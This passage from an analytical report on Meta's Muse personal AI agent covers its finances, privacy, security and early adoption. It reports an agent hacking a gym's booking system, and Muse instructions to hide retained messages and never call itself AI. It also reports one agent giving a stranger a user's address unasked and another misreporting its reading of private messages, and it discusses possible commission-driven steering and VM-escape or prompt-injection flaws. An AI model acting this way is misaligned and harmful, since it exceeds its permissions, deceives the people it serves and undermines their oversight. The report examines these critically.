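The network does not exist yet, and Zuckerberg spoke of it as something Meta still had to build. Veiga reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts by the October call. The two countries have about 380 million people, so if Muse users were spread evenly, only about one in 40 of the people a user deals with would have Muse. The share will be higher in some groups of friends, but people will still have to send messages themselves to arrange most dinners.

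The evidence that Muse can attract businesses is better. OpenTable, Spotify and Ticketmaster are already partners. Zuckerberg said Plaid, a payments company, had never seen a connection to another service generate so much traffic. More users give businesses a reason to support Muse, and more businesses give people a reason to use it. That would be a network effect as well, though a few partnerships and a burst of traffic don't show that it has begun.

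More agents can also make each one less useful. Axios reports that services are preparing for a flood of agents that keep trying to get tickets and bookings. 404 Media describes an Australian man who asked his agent to sign him up for gym classes, and the agent hacked the gym's booking system and cancelled other people's reservations. If every member had an equally capable agent, the gym would still have the same number of places.

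Even if agents form a large network, Meta may not control it. Eastmoney reports that Meta has worked with others in the industry on an open protocol, a shared set of rules that lets different agents deal with one another. This would help the network grow, because a business could connect once and serve every agent that follows the rules. But agents from Google or OpenAI could join too. Email works this way, and no provider owns the network. WhatsApp keeps its users partly because their friends are there. Muse could keep users in the same way only if they gained something from dealing with other Muse agents that they couldn't get from dealing with any other agent.

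### How Zuckerberg expects Muse to earn money

On the October call, Zuckerberg outlined a business model with five parts:

| Part | Who pays | What for |
|---|---|---|
| Free use | Nobody | Most people's ordinary use of Muse |
| Commissions | Merchants | Purchases that Muse helps to bring about |
| Subscriptions | Heavy users | The best models and more computing power |
| Business plans | Business owners and employers | Using Muse to expand a business or at work |
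| Optional link to Meta's apps | Advertisers, indirectly | Better-chosen content and advertisements |

Zuckerberg said that Meta's apps already earn several hundred dollars a year from each user in the United States. Based on what people have bought through Muse so far, he expects Muse to earn more than that per user in the long run, though he said this would take time. Bell (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*, also reports the forecast.

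The last part of the business model is advertising. Meta promises to keep Muse's conversations out of its ad systems, but users will be able to connect Muse to Meta's other apps to improve the content and ads they see there. An agent's information about what its user is about to buy could be very valuable for targeting those ads. If better targeting had raised Meta's advertising revenue by 1% in the third quarter, it would have added about $630 million, more than half of what the apps earned outside advertising.

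## The investors' doubt: spending far ahead of new revenue

Even if Muse eventually earns more per user than Meta's apps do, as Zuckerberg predicts, Meta has to pay for the computers first. Sceptics doubt that new revenue will arrive before much of that equipment is out of date.

### How the 2026 budget grew

Meta's capital spending was $39.2 billion in 2024 and $72.2 billion in 2025. If 2026 spending falls in the middle of Meta's latest forecast range, it will be about $140 billion, nearly doubling for the second year in a row.

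Investors had their first warning on 29 October 2025, when Meta (2025) told them to expect a "notably larger" increase in dollars in 2026 than in 2025. Zuckerberg said on that day's call that Meta wanted to be sure it was not underinvesting. The shares plunged, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025), because investors feared that the money would not pay off. Meta gave its first range for 2026 in January and has changed it three times since:

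| Date in 2026 | Expected capital spending for 2026 | Middle of the range | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January | $115–135 billion | $125 billion | First range |
| 29 April | $125–145 billion | $135 billion | Both ends up by $10 billion |
| 29 July | $130–145 billion | $137.5 billion | Lower end up by $5 billion |
| 21 October | $135–145 billion | $140 billion | Lower end up by $5 billion |

Even the bottom of the spending range that Meta (2026) published in January with its 2025 results was 59% above 2025 spending. In April, Meta (2026) attributed a further $10 billion increase mainly to higher component prices and, to a lesser extent, to data centres for later years. Much of that $10 billion would therefore cover higher prices for equipment Meta already planned to buy, without adding computing power.

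Witman writes that investors "have flinched" at each increase in spending. By July they also had to consider a drop in Meta's quarterly free cash flow from $8.55 billion to $784 million in a year, which Reuters covered in *Meta Cash Flow Craters As Zuckerberg Doubles Down On AI Spending* (2026).

Meta published its results after the market closed on October 21, and its shares rose more than 5% in after-hours trading, Gerut reports. That gain later shrank to 2%, according to MarketWatch's *Meta's stock rises as investors glimpse an opportunity* (2026). Before trading opened the next morning, the shares were down about 3%, a loss of about $50 billion in market value, according to Reuters' *Meta falls as investors balance Muse growth with rising AI costs* (2026). They fell by nearly 7% that day, roughly wiping out their gain for the year. 中新经纬's *Meta人工智能支出导致自由现金流为负，股价暴跌近7%* (2026), citing CNBC,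 reports that investors were increasingly worried about Meta's ability to repay what it borrows.

Spending may not explain the whole fall. Worries about AI were pulling down technology shares that morning, and a New Mexico judge had just ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a privacy case, an order Meta plans to appeal. But the order came hours before the results, so investors already knew about it when they were bidding the shares up.

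Meta has given no spending figure for 2027. On the July call, Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley mentioned public comments about doubling capacity that year and asked what it would mean for spending. Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, declined to give an outlook but said Meta's plans aimed at "maximizing 2026 and 2027 capacity" (Meta, *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026) reports that in October Meta was still working on its 2027 budget and planned to keep investing heavily.

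Melissa Otto of S&P Global estimates that the industry will spend $790 billion on technology infrastructure in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027. If Meta's spending grew at the same rate, it would exceed $210 billion in 2027. That figure is an illustration, not a forecast, but Meta has said nothing that rules it out.

### Where the cash has gone

Free cash flow in the third quarter was negative for the first time since 2012, according to MarketWatch. Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, points out that other large technology companies had got there before Meta. The change took only two quarters:

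| Quarter | Cash from operations | Capital spending | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $30.0 billion | $19.4 billion | $10.6 billion |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $36.2 billion | $22.1 billion | $14.1 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $32.2 billion | $19.8 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $31.9 billion | $31.1 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $32.8 billion | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion |

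Cash from operations grew by about 9% over the year, while capital spending grew by 80%.

Free cash flow will probably be worse in the last quarter of 2026. Meta spent about $86 billion in the first nine months. It would have to spend another $49 billion in three months to reach the bottom of its October range, and $59 billion to reach the top. Its operations generated no more than $36.2 billion in any of the five quarters above. Unless that figure jumps, spending within the range would leave free cash flow for the quarter at about minus $13 billion or lower. Meta could still spend less than the range; in the third quarter it spent about $6 billion less than analysts had expected.

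Free cash flow also leaves out some of what Meta pays. In the first half of 2026, Meta paid $2.7 billion in dividends and $8.7 billion in taxes connected with the shares it gives employees, which together used up most of its $13.2 billion of free cash flow for the period.

Meta has borrowed to cover the gap, raising $29.9 billion in the last quarter of 2025 and $24.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026. At the end of 2024, its cash and securities exceeded its long-term debt by $49 billion. By the end of September 2026, its debt of $83.7 billion slightly exceeded its cash and securities.

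This doesn't put Meta in danger of default. Its operations generated about $133 billion in cash over the last four quarters, so it could in principle repay the whole debt with less than eight months of that cash. Shareholders have more to worry about, because they get only what is left after Meta pays its lenders and buys its servers.

Investors are already getting less from share buybacks. Meta spent $26 billion on them in 2025, which gave each remaining share a claim on a larger part of the profit, but it bought back no shares in the last quarter of that year or in the first half of 2026.

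In October, Meta announced non-voting shares called Class C. They will arrive in January 2027 in what amounts to a two-for-one split, according to Eastmoney, and Meta can use them to raise money, pay employees and buy companies. The split itself takes nothing from existing shareholders, but if Meta later sold new Class C shares to pay for data centres, it would divide its profit among more owners. Meta says it has no specific plan to do so. Brent Thill, an analyst at Jefferies, told clients he expects Meta's funding plans to remain a "key focus".

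Zuckerberg will keep his majority of the votes however many shares Meta sells, so investors who think the spending is a mistake can sell their own shares but can't outvote him.

### What $140 billion costs in later years

Most of the 2026 spending will reduce Meta's profit only in later years, through the annual charges that accountants call depreciation. Suppose Meta spends $140 billion in 2026 and writes it off evenly over 5.5 years, an assumed life for a server:

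$140 billion ÷ 5.5 years ≈ $25 billion a year

That figure excludes electricity, staff and interest. It is about 30% of Meta's operating profit for 2025, and nearly six times what the apps now earn in a year from everything except advertising. It also equals a full year of Meta's depreciation at the rate of the second quarter of 2026, which was $6.4 billion for the quarter. One year's purchases could therefore double Meta's depreciation, not counting any reduction as older equipment drops out of the accounts.

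The example treats everything Meta buys as a server, but buildings last much longer. If a third of the money went on buildings that last 25 years, the annual charge would fall to about $19 billion. If better chips also made the servers obsolete after three years, the charge would rise to about $33 billion. Depreciation starts only when an asset comes into use, so a half-built data centre adds nothing to the charge.

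A bigger simplification is that the example counts only one year of purchases. If Meta spent $140 billion in each of three years, under the same assumptions its annual depreciation on those purchases would reach about $76 billion by the third year. For comparison, Meta's operating profit in 2025 was $83 billion.

The timing of Muse's revenue matters because servers have short lives. Railway companies that built too early could wait for passengers, since track lasts for decades, but a server that Meta installs at the end of 2026 will be halfway through its 5.5-year life by the autumn of 2029. Zuckerberg thinks Muse could be highly profitable within a few years if it keeps getting cheaper to run. If that takes three years, the servers Meta is buying now will be more than halfway through their lives before the profit arrives, and Meta will have to buy new ones to continue.

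Li responds that Meta is building data centres and networks for 2028 and beyond, but can decide later how many servers to put in them. This limits the damage if people adopt AI more slowly than Meta expects, because an empty data centre costs less than a full one, and buildings last longer than servers. It doesn't reduce the risk from the servers Meta is buying for 2026 and 2027, when it wants as much capacity as it can get.

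Li had been worried too. Wang recalls that at an executive gathering in Hawaii at the end of 2025, she took him aside many times to tell him that the new model had to work. She said Meta would be fine if the model was good, but that the result would be "very, very bad in financial terms" if it was bad. Zuckerberg remembers asking Wang at around the same time whether he was sure, since Meta was about to write a cheque for "$100 billion or $200 billion". Zuckerberg was speaking loosely, but Meta announced its first spending range a few weeks later, before anyone outside the company had seen the model.

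By the time Wang told this story in October 2026, Muse Spark and Muse Wonder had made Meta competitive again, so the failure Li feared had not happened. Her fear was about the model, though, and a good model only makes sales possible. Investors are still waiting to find out how much people will buy.

### The comparison with Reality Labs

Meta has asked its shareholders to be patient before. Reality Labs, its headset and glasses division, has lost more than $85 billion since the start of 2021. In 2025 the division had revenue of $2.2 billion and an operating loss of $19.2 billion, up from $17.7 billion in 2024.

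Meta's spending on personal agents uncomfortably resembles its spending on virtual reality. Zuckerberg was convinced that virtual reality would be the next way for people to use computers, Meta could pay for it out of advertising profits, and his voting control meant that nobody could stop him. He now has a similar conviction about personal agents, and the amounts are larger. Meta's capital spending for 2026 alone will exceed everything Reality Labs has lost in more than five years.

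However, those two figures measure different things. The Reality Labs loss is money Meta spent on research, staff and products and did not earn back, while capital spending buys equipment that Meta still owns at the end of the year. The design work for a headset that people don't want is of little use for selling advertisements, but if people don't want Muse, Meta can use its servers to choose advertisements, train models or run other companies' software. Zuckerberg told analysts in July that Meta was getting many offers for its computing capacity at well above what it had paid.

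This difference is real, but it gives less protection than it seems to. The offers came when the whole industry was short of computers. Meta would most want to sell capacity if demand for AI had disappointed, but then its competitors would be trying to sell theirs too, and the capacity would be worth less.

People also took to Muse much faster than they took to virtual reality, although signing up for a free agent is a smaller commitment than buying a headset. Meta is slowing its work on virtual reality and moving money to personal superintelligence, which it now puts first. It therefore expects the Reality Labs loss to narrow to about $15 billion in 2027, about $4 billion less than in 2025. That saving would cover roughly 3% of a $140 billion budget.

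Investors can learn from the comparison that Zuckerberg is willing to lose money for many years on an idea he believes in. But it is a poor way to estimate how much Meta would lose if Muse failed, because most of what Meta is buying has other uses.

### What advertising already pays for

Meta's best reply to the sceptics is the growth of its advertising business, which has little to do with Muse. Advertising revenue in the third quarter was 26% higher than a year earlier, an increase of about $13 billion, and the computers that train and run Meta's AI models also help it choose posts and advertisements. Without the legal charge for the settlement with the states, its operating profit would have risen by 11%.

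Meta has measured some of these effects. In the second quarter, improvements to the models that choose ads on Facebook raised clicks by 8.3% and conversions by 15.7%. In the third quarter, one improvement to the ranking of Reels, Instagram's short videos, increased time spent watching them by more than 4%. Meta has also begun using the Muse models to work out what posts are about. In offline tests, they did this better than the older systems and cost more than 80% less per item, according to EconoTimes. Meta hasn't said whether it has made the same savings in live use.

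The computers Meta bought in 2026 would cover their purchase price without any revenue from Muse if they kept advertising revenue about 10% higher than it would otherwise have been for as long as they lasted. At the third quarter's pace, Meta takes in about $252 billion a year from advertisements, and the $25 billion of annual depreciation in the example is about 10% of that. The extra revenue would not also cover the computers' electricity or give shareholders a profit.

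A 10% improvement is plausible, since Meta reports a 15.7% rise in conversions from a set of improvements. But more conversions don't necessarily mean more revenue for Meta, since advertisers may get the extra sales from the same budget. It's also unclear how much of the recent growth came from AI. Advertising revenue grew by 22% in 2025, when Meta was spending about half as much on equipment, and Li attributed this year's higher advertising prices partly to a better economy. At most, the growth figures show that the spending has done no visible harm to the business and has probably helped it.

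Meta's costs have grown faster than its revenue in every quarter of 2026 so far, even without the legal and severance charges. In the third quarter, Meta took in $13.4 billion more than a year earlier, but its operating profit without the settlement rose by only $2.4 billion, or 11%. It kept about 18 cents of each extra dollar as operating profit, compared with 40 cents of every dollar it took in a year earlier. Because depreciation lags behind spending, the third-quarter profit reflects only a small part of the cost of what Meta has bought this year.

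Analysts were mostly more optimistic than the market. Reuters reports that at least 13 brokerages raised their price targets after the October results. Benjamin Black of Deutsche Bank thought investors were starting to see computing infrastructure as a source of revenue and not only a cost. David Wagner, a portfolio manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, told MarketWatch that the growth proved AI spending was improving the existing business, a stronger claim than the figures support. Jeffrey Wlodarczak of Pivotal raised his target from $930 to $960, when the share price was near $700, citing how much people were using Muse.

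Analysts raised their price targets on the day the shares fell, and both reactions can be reasonable. Revenue and profit before the legal charge were good, and an analyst who expects the spending to pay off will value the company on those. An investor who isn't sure will give more weight to the cash already spent. Jake Behan of Direxion, an investment firm, took a view between these. He thought the market was willing to give Zuckerberg some credit, but that Meta still had to show it could make meaningful revenue from the product. He was writing after the shares had risen in late trading, and by the next day the market was less willing to give that credit.

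The sceptics' strongest evidence may be an answer Zuckerberg gave in July. Nowak asked him which of Meta's new businesses would grow first in 2026 and 2027 and give investors a measurable return on the capital. Zuckerberg listed several, including consumer products, services for developers and the sale of computing power, and said he was optimistic about all of them, but he did not name a product, an amount or a date. Otto wrote before the October results that investors still wanted to know how the spending would turn into returns. By October, Meta had suggested that its AI businesses might begin to add revenue in 2027, with large-scale sales taking longer.

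### How much of the spending belongs to Muse

Meta does not disclose how much of its capital spending is for Muse, or whether Muse makes or loses money. It reports results for only two divisions, its apps and Reality Labs.

The dates suggest that Meta planned little of its 2026 spending specifically for Muse. It published its first spending range in January, before Wang's team had built the prototype it showed to the board. The midpoint of the range has since risen by $15 billion, and Meta attributed most of the biggest increase to component prices. Meta would almost certainly still have spent well over $100 billion this year if it had never launched Muse.

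Muse could still be expensive, though. Servers that Meta ordered for other purposes may now be running people's agents, and those servers are unavailable for advertising or for sale. A fair charge would depend on how much of the capacity Muse uses, regardless of why Meta ordered it. For each tenth of the 2026 spending that Muse used, its share would be $14 billion of equipment, with about $2.5 billion of depreciation a year.

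The cost of training is harder to divide among products. Meta used Muse Wonder's training run to produce a model for the agent, for its coding product and for outside developers, and it is testing the same model on its advertising systems. It would have to pay for that run even if it closed one of those products, so there is no single correct way to divide the cost. Assigning all of it to Muse would make almost any level of revenue look like a failure, while assigning none would let Meta call Muse profitable as soon as users and merchants covered the cost of running it.

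Muse's share will matter much more from 2027, because without the agent Meta would have far less reason to build the capacity it plans for a billion users. Investors will find it hard to track Muse's financial results. They could watch the losses at Reality Labs grow because Meta reports them every quarter, but unless it starts to report Muse separately, a loss on the agent would probably show up only as a slightly smaller profit in the apps division, which made $102 billion in 2025.

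## The critics' doubt: a personal agent from an advertising company

Meta can earn money through Muse only from people who let the agent into their accounts. Muse can't renegotiate a bill without reading the contract, or earn a commission without a way to pay, so Meta is asking people to trust it with their mail and their money. Privacy groups, security researchers and several reviewers think people should hesitate before doing so.

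Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US privacy group, objects even to the word "agent". A human agent, such as a lawyer, usually has a legal duty to put the client's interests first. In EPIC's *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*, she warns that the word may lead people to think an AI agent has a similar duty, when it has none. She writes that many people suspect Muse is another of Meta's ploys to "scoop up as much personal data as possible".

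### What Muse records about people

The best evidence on what Muse collects comes from its own instructions, which users can open in the product's file browser. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) found that Muse updates its notes every hour, both on its user and on people who appear in the user's chats, messages and emails. The notes cover how people met, what they argue about, and the "tensions and alliances" within a group of friends. Muse also analyses each day's conversations overnight. It has instructions to infer goals that users "have not said out loud" and to learn which prompts work on them, with the example of a user who responds better to short nudges after 10 PM. Meta did not dispute TIME's account of the notes, the overnight analysis or the instructions.

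A good assistant needs some of this information. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) gives the example of a dinner party, for which Muse remembers the guests' dietary restrictions before it sends the invitations. To do that, it has to keep notes on people who may never have heard of Muse. Those guests have no settings to change and no file browser for reading the notes about them. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, warns that 3.9 billion users of Meta's apps could feed the agent's memory. That number is an upper limit, since most of them don't know anyone with a Muse account. Meta replies that Muse remembers information about others that its users "choose to share", but the guests didn't make that choice.

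Users themselves have more control. They can export Muse's files, disconnect a service and tell Muse to forget something. But TIME found that the original message may stay in the chat, and that Muse's instructions forbid it to mention this. Zetik's *Meta's Muse Draws Privacy Criticism After 900,000 Downloads in 1 Week* (2026), which summarises tests by WIRED, adds that users could not switch Muse's memory off completely, and that Muse repeatedly pressed them to connect their email, bank accounts and documents.

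Meta deserves some credit for letting people read Muse's instructions, which made TIME's analysis possible. David Singleton, who runs engineering for consumer products at Meta Superintelligence Labs, says the company wants users to be able to explore the system. Few users are likely to read the instructions, and most will know Muse through conversation. The instructions include the line "You are becoming someone", and in voice mode Muse is instructed never to refer to itself as AI. People tell a friend things they wouldn't type into a search box, so Muse probably learns more by seeming friendly.

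Some of what Muse learns reaches Meta. The company uses people's interactions with Muse to train its models unless they turn off a setting labelled "Help improve our AI models". Meta says it sanitises the data. Muse agents also write up general lessons from their work, such as when a reminder is most persuasive, and send them to Meta after removing names and other identifying details. The agent is a language model, so it can miss identifying details. A story about a rare illness in a small town may identify someone even if it doesn't name them. Meta describes these lessons as a way to "improve the overall product", which leaves it unclear whether opting out of training also stops agents from sending them.

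Walsh (2026), in *Meta's Muse AI agent is a commercial surveillance network*, takes the harshest view of these findings. His title suggests that Meta holds the dossiers. Meta says they stay on each user's virtual machine and that only training data and lessons without names leave it. That is still a lot of information for an advertising company to receive from people's private lives, but less than his title implies.

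### The advertising promise and its exceptions

Meta promises that Muse does not share a person's conversations, or the data on their virtual machine, with its ad systems. This is stricter than its rule for the Meta AI chatbot. Gizmodo's *Meta’s New Privacy Policy Opens Up AI Chats for Targeted Ads* reports that Meta changed its privacy policy to let it use people's interactions with its AI services to target ads on its social networks. Someone who asks Meta AI about running shoes may then see ads for them on Instagram. Asking Muse the same question should not affect the ads they see, but users could confuse the two assistants.

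The Next Web calls the promise "a policy rather than a property of the system". Meta has chosen to keep the data away from its ad systems, and nothing in the ordinary version of Muse prevents it from changing that decision. According to SiliconANGLE, Singleton conceded to WIRED that Meta could technically look inside users' virtual machines, though its rules forbid it. Meta can also change its policies, as it did with the one for its AI services.

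The link to Meta's apps that Zuckerberg announced in October is one exception. Users can already connect Facebook and Instagram so that Muse can draw on them, for example to turn a saved recipe video into a shopping list. The new link would work in the other direction, using information from Muse to influence the posts and ads that people see. In describing it, Zuckerberg did not say whether that information would be a broad interest such as "running", a list of recent purchases or the conversations themselves. He also did not say whether users who later disconnected Muse could remove the information from the ad systems.

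The link is optional, and plenty of people might accept it in return for fewer irrelevant ads. But if Muse asks for it as persistently as WIRED found it asking people to connect their bank accounts, many will agree just to stop the requests.

Information can also reach Meta's ad systems without passing through Muse's conversations. Many online shops report their sales to Meta to measure whether their advertising works. Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, part of a project that tracks changes in companies' terms, found that Facebook had also expanded what it collects about people's use of other companies' products, online and in person. If Muse buys a pair of shoes and the shop reports the sale, Meta may learn about the purchase just as it would if the customer had bought them personally. According to Zetik, critics have warned that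 Muse could shape ads indirectly, and this is one way that could happen.

Commissions also create a record of each sale, because Meta can't charge a merchant without knowing that the sale took place. This billing data could reveal what someone bought, from whom and for how much, even if nobody at Meta read what the person wrote to Muse. The promise in the launch announcement covers only conversations and data on the virtual machine, so Meta would need to extend it to cover billing records.

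### Muse Confidential VM

Meta has a technical answer to the complaint that people must take its word. At launch it announced Muse Confidential VM, which would encrypt a user's whole virtual machine, including conversations, with a key that only the user holds. Meta promised it for "later this year". TIME reported on 6 October that it was not yet available, and Eastmoney reported that Zuckerberg was still telling analysts on 21 October that it would come soon.

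Encrypting stored files is easy, but a computer normally has to decrypt data to work on it, and the computer's owner can then read it. Meta plans to avoid this by running each machine in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that keeps data in memory hidden even from the company that owns the server. In systems of this kind, the user's device requests a signed measurement from the processor, which serves as a fingerprint of the software running inside. The device compares this with the fingerprint of the approved software and releases the key only if they match. If Meta had added a program to copy emails, the fingerprints would differ and the device would withhold the key.

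Meta has built something similar for WhatsApp. The security company Trail of Bits audited it before launch and found several flaws that compromised users' privacy, all of which Meta fixed. According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), such environments "aren't a silver bullet". Any input that the measurement leaves out can become a weakness, because somebody could alter it without changing the fingerprint. Meta let outsiders examine its work and publish what they found, which is a good sign for Muse. The audit also suggests that nobody should rely on Confidential VM until outsiders have examined that too.

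The WhatsApp feature does jobs such as summarising messages, but a personal agent is harder to protect because it browses the web, writes its own programs and sends text to a large model. In *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, Sheasha (2026) explains that the launch version sends limited data out of the virtual machine for inference and for telemetry (reports on how the software is running). Unless the servers that run the model have the same protection as the virtual machine, Meta could still read a user's mail while Muse works on it.

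Zuckerberg also described the confidential version as something users turn on. Most people keep default settings, so unless Meta makes it the default, it will mainly protect those who already worry about privacy. Encryption also wouldn't stop the model from favouring certain shops, which it could do without sending any data back to Meta.

### An agent paid by merchants

Commissions could also give Meta a reason to steer what its users buy. Suppose a customer asks Muse to buy a coffee machine. One shop sells it for $190 and pays Meta no commission, while another sells the same machine for $200 and pays a hypothetical 5%. If Muse buys from the second shop, Meta earns $10 and the customer pays $10 more.

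The size of the conflict depends on the rates Meta sets. If both shops paid 5%, Meta would earn $9.50 from one and $10 from the other, and the 50-cent difference would give it little reason to mislead the customer. Most of the conflict comes from shops that pay different rates or none. Charging every shop the same rate would remove much of it, though Meta would still earn nothing when Muse advised the customer to repair the old machine.

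People already use intermediaries that are paid by sellers. Travel agents and insurance brokers often live on commission, and price-comparison websites take money from the companies they list. But a comparison website usually shows several offers, so visitors can see what they are turning down, while an agent may return only one. Muse's log and visible browser would let a customer check which shops it visited, but would not show the shops it never considered.

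What Muse knows about people makes the conflict more serious. If Muse learns that someone responds to short messages after 10 PM, using this to remind them to go to bed is harmless, even helpful, but the same knowledge would also help to sell them things. An advertiser on Facebook has to guess when a person might buy, and pays for a slot that Meta labels as an advertisement. A suggestion from an assistant that seems to be on the customer's side has no such label unless Meta adds one.

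If Meta were caught steering users, it could lose people it took years to win, some of whom pay up to $100 a month for a subscription. But that risk deters Meta only if someone can detect the steering. The launch announcement explains how Muse pays for a purchase and what protection the buyer gets, but not how Muse chooses between sellers. Meta also discloses less about its older business than it used to. Open Terms Archive found that Facebook's revised policy no longer details the information it uses to decide which ads and commercial content to show.

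Outsiders could test whether Muse steers shoppers toward merchants that pay commissions by giving many similar accounts the same shopping request and recording which seller Muse picks and the total price. Finding that paying merchants win more often wouldn't prove steering, because they may also have better technical connections to Muse. Purchases from them would then fail less often, which is a legitimate reason to prefer them. A more convincing test would follow a merchant that starts or stops paying while its prices, delivery and technical connection stay the same. If Muse's choices changed with the payments, that would be strong evidence of steering.

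Researchers would need roughly 1,600 requests before a change and 1,600 after it to detect reliably that a merchant's share of Muse's choices had risen from 50% to 55%. No individual customer buys enough to notice a bias of that size, but across millions of purchases it could be worth a great deal to Meta and the merchant. Researchers would also need to know who pays and how much, which only Meta and the merchants can tell them.

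Steering could arise without anyone at Meta deciding on it. If the company trained Muse to complete more purchases, the model might learn to choose the shops where its purchases go through most easily, and those would tend to be Meta's partners. A promise not to sell placement would not prevent this, even if Meta kept it. Regular tests would reveal it, and Meta could run them at far lower cost than anyone else.

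### Security flaws and unwelcome surprises

Even a loyal agent can expose its user's data. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, reported that Meta's engineers had found several serious flaws in the weeks before 8 September. Some were in the Linux software that separates virtual machines from one another and from the server they run on. Someone who breaks through it may reach other people's machines or Meta's internal systems. According to a source at Meta and internal documents that Koebler saw, at least one flaw could have let an ordinary Muse user access sensitive company databases.

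The flaws were serious enough to reach Zuckerberg. According to an internal post by Meta executives, the repair work began on 27 August, less than two weeks before launch, and lasted a "handful of weeks and weekends", so some of it probably continued after the public began using Muse. Koebler's source complained of "half-baked protections" and said many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable. Koebler notes that a security push before a big launch is not unusual. Meta told him it was proud of its work to make Muse "safe, secure and private".

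This account comes from one person inside a company where people disagreed about the launch. But the executives confirmed the rush in their post, which fits newspaper reports that competition hurried Muse out, something Meta denies.

Outside researchers also found security flaws. On 22 September, *Meta Muse already has a majorly worrying zero-day security issue* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a flaw that Meta knew about but had neither fixed nor commented on. Five days later, Reuters' *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026), based on reporting by The Information, said a researcher had told Meta about a flaw that could have let an attacker into a user's virtual machine. According to Reuters, Meta at first gave the flaw its third-highest severity level and strengthened its safety warning to users.

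Koebler and Reuters describe access that an attacker could have gained, not an actual theft of data. The researcher in the Reuters story also reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find problems before criminals do. Meta offers up to $300,000 for escaping the virtual machine and up to $130,000 for taking over a single user's agent with misleading text. Still, a mailbox, a payment method and notes on someone's friends, all in one place, would be worth a lot to a thief.

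Users have also reported problems that involved no attacker. In Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users*, Martin Shelton describes a man who asked Muse to sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. The man said Muse agreed to a bad price and gave the buyer his home address. The buyer drove half an hour, found nobody expecting him and left angry, and Muse never told the man about the visit. Shelton also cites a technology columnist who reported that Muse had read his private messages without explicit permission. According to the headline of TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission*, Muse then gave a false account of what it was doing.

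A few anecdotes can't show how often Muse goes wrong among millions of users, but they are relevant to Meta's claim that Muse checks with people before sensitive actions. Almost anyone would consider it sensitive to give a stranger someone's home address, and if the seller's account is right, no approval step stopped Muse from doing so. Sheasha, a vice-president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had warned on launch day that Muse "can and will still make mistakes". Meta designed the system to limit the damage from mistakes, assuming that the agent might be under attack, but this design helps less when the damage comes from one ordinary message to the wrong person.

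### The settlement and the penalty

Critics would probably worry less about these gaps if another company had made Muse. Two cases from 2026 explain much of the distrust, although neither concerns the agent.

Gerut reports that Meta's August settlement with 48 states over teenagers' mental health will cost the company about $18 billion over the next decade, depending on whether TikTok and YouTube cooperate. The settlement was the reason for the third quarter's $9.9 billion charge. The states' complaint resembles the worry about commissions, since in both cases Meta earns money from behaviour that may not be good for the user. A settlement is weaker evidence than a verdict, but the size of this one suggests that Meta did not expect to defeat the complaint.

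The other case, which led to New Mexico's $25 billion penalty against Meta, is about data obtained by Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. It used a personality-quiz app to get information on tens of millions of Facebook users, most of whom had never used the app. The app collected their details because their friends had used it, much as Muse now keeps notes on people whose friends use it. A jury had found more than 43 million violations, for which the penalty could have been nearly $220 billion. Meta plans to appeal the $25 billion penalty.

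An outside developer took the Facebook data, whereas Muse's notes stay on machines that Meta controls and, if its security holds, nobody else can reach. Meta has also made a public promise about Muse and advertising that is specific enough for a court to enforce. The New Mexico penalty works out at roughly $580 per violation. At that rate, one violation for each of Muse's 10 million accounts would cost Meta about $5.8 billion. Another court might use a very different figure, but the risk gives Meta a solid financial reason to keep that promise.

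The threat is slow, though. The Cambridge Analytica scandal broke in 2018, the penalty came eight years later, and the appeal will delay it further.

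## How many people use Muse and keep using it

Distrust of Meta hasn't stopped people from trying Muse. On 18 September, ten days after its launch, Muse passed ChatGPT to become the top free iPhone app in the United States, as Hall reported in *Meta's new Muse AI agent app overtakes ChatGPT as top iPhone app* (2026). A month later, Zuckerberg told analysts that it had been first almost every day since. But Apple's chart mainly reflects recent downloads, and most people who want ChatGPT already have it, so Muse could lead the chart for weeks with a small fraction of ChatGPT's users.

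### Downloads, set-ups and people who come back

Most published figures for Muse count people who have tried it or set it up, whether or not they have used it since. The exceptions are two weekly figures in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, which draws on Meta's internal data. Ingham's *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (2026) gives the newest total.

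| When | Number | What it counts | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week | More than 500,000 | People who used Muse | The Information |
| First two weeks or so | 2.5 million | Downloads of the app | Sensor Tower, a market research firm |
| Late September | "Millions" | People who had tried Muse | Zuckerberg, at Connect |
| Some weeks after launch | More than 3 million | People who gave Muse a prompt in a week | The Information |
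| Some weeks after launch | More than 4 million | People who used it in any way in a week | The Information |
| 21 October | More than 10 million | People in the US and Canada who had set up Muse | Zuckerberg, on the earnings call |
| 9 November | More than 11 million | Users in the US and Canada | Ingham |

Muse had about 900,000 downloads in its first week, according to Zetik's headline, while The Information reported more than 500,000 users. Part of the gap is probably people who installed the app but never set up Muse by creating an agent, though the two counts may not cover exactly the same days. People can also create an agent on the web without downloading anything, so the download count may leave out some users.

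Daily use is a harder test. On the October call, Zuckerberg said that about 25% of the people who had set up Muse used it on any given day, according to Eastmoney:

10 million × 25% = 2.5 million people a day

That is about one in 150 people in the United States and Canada.

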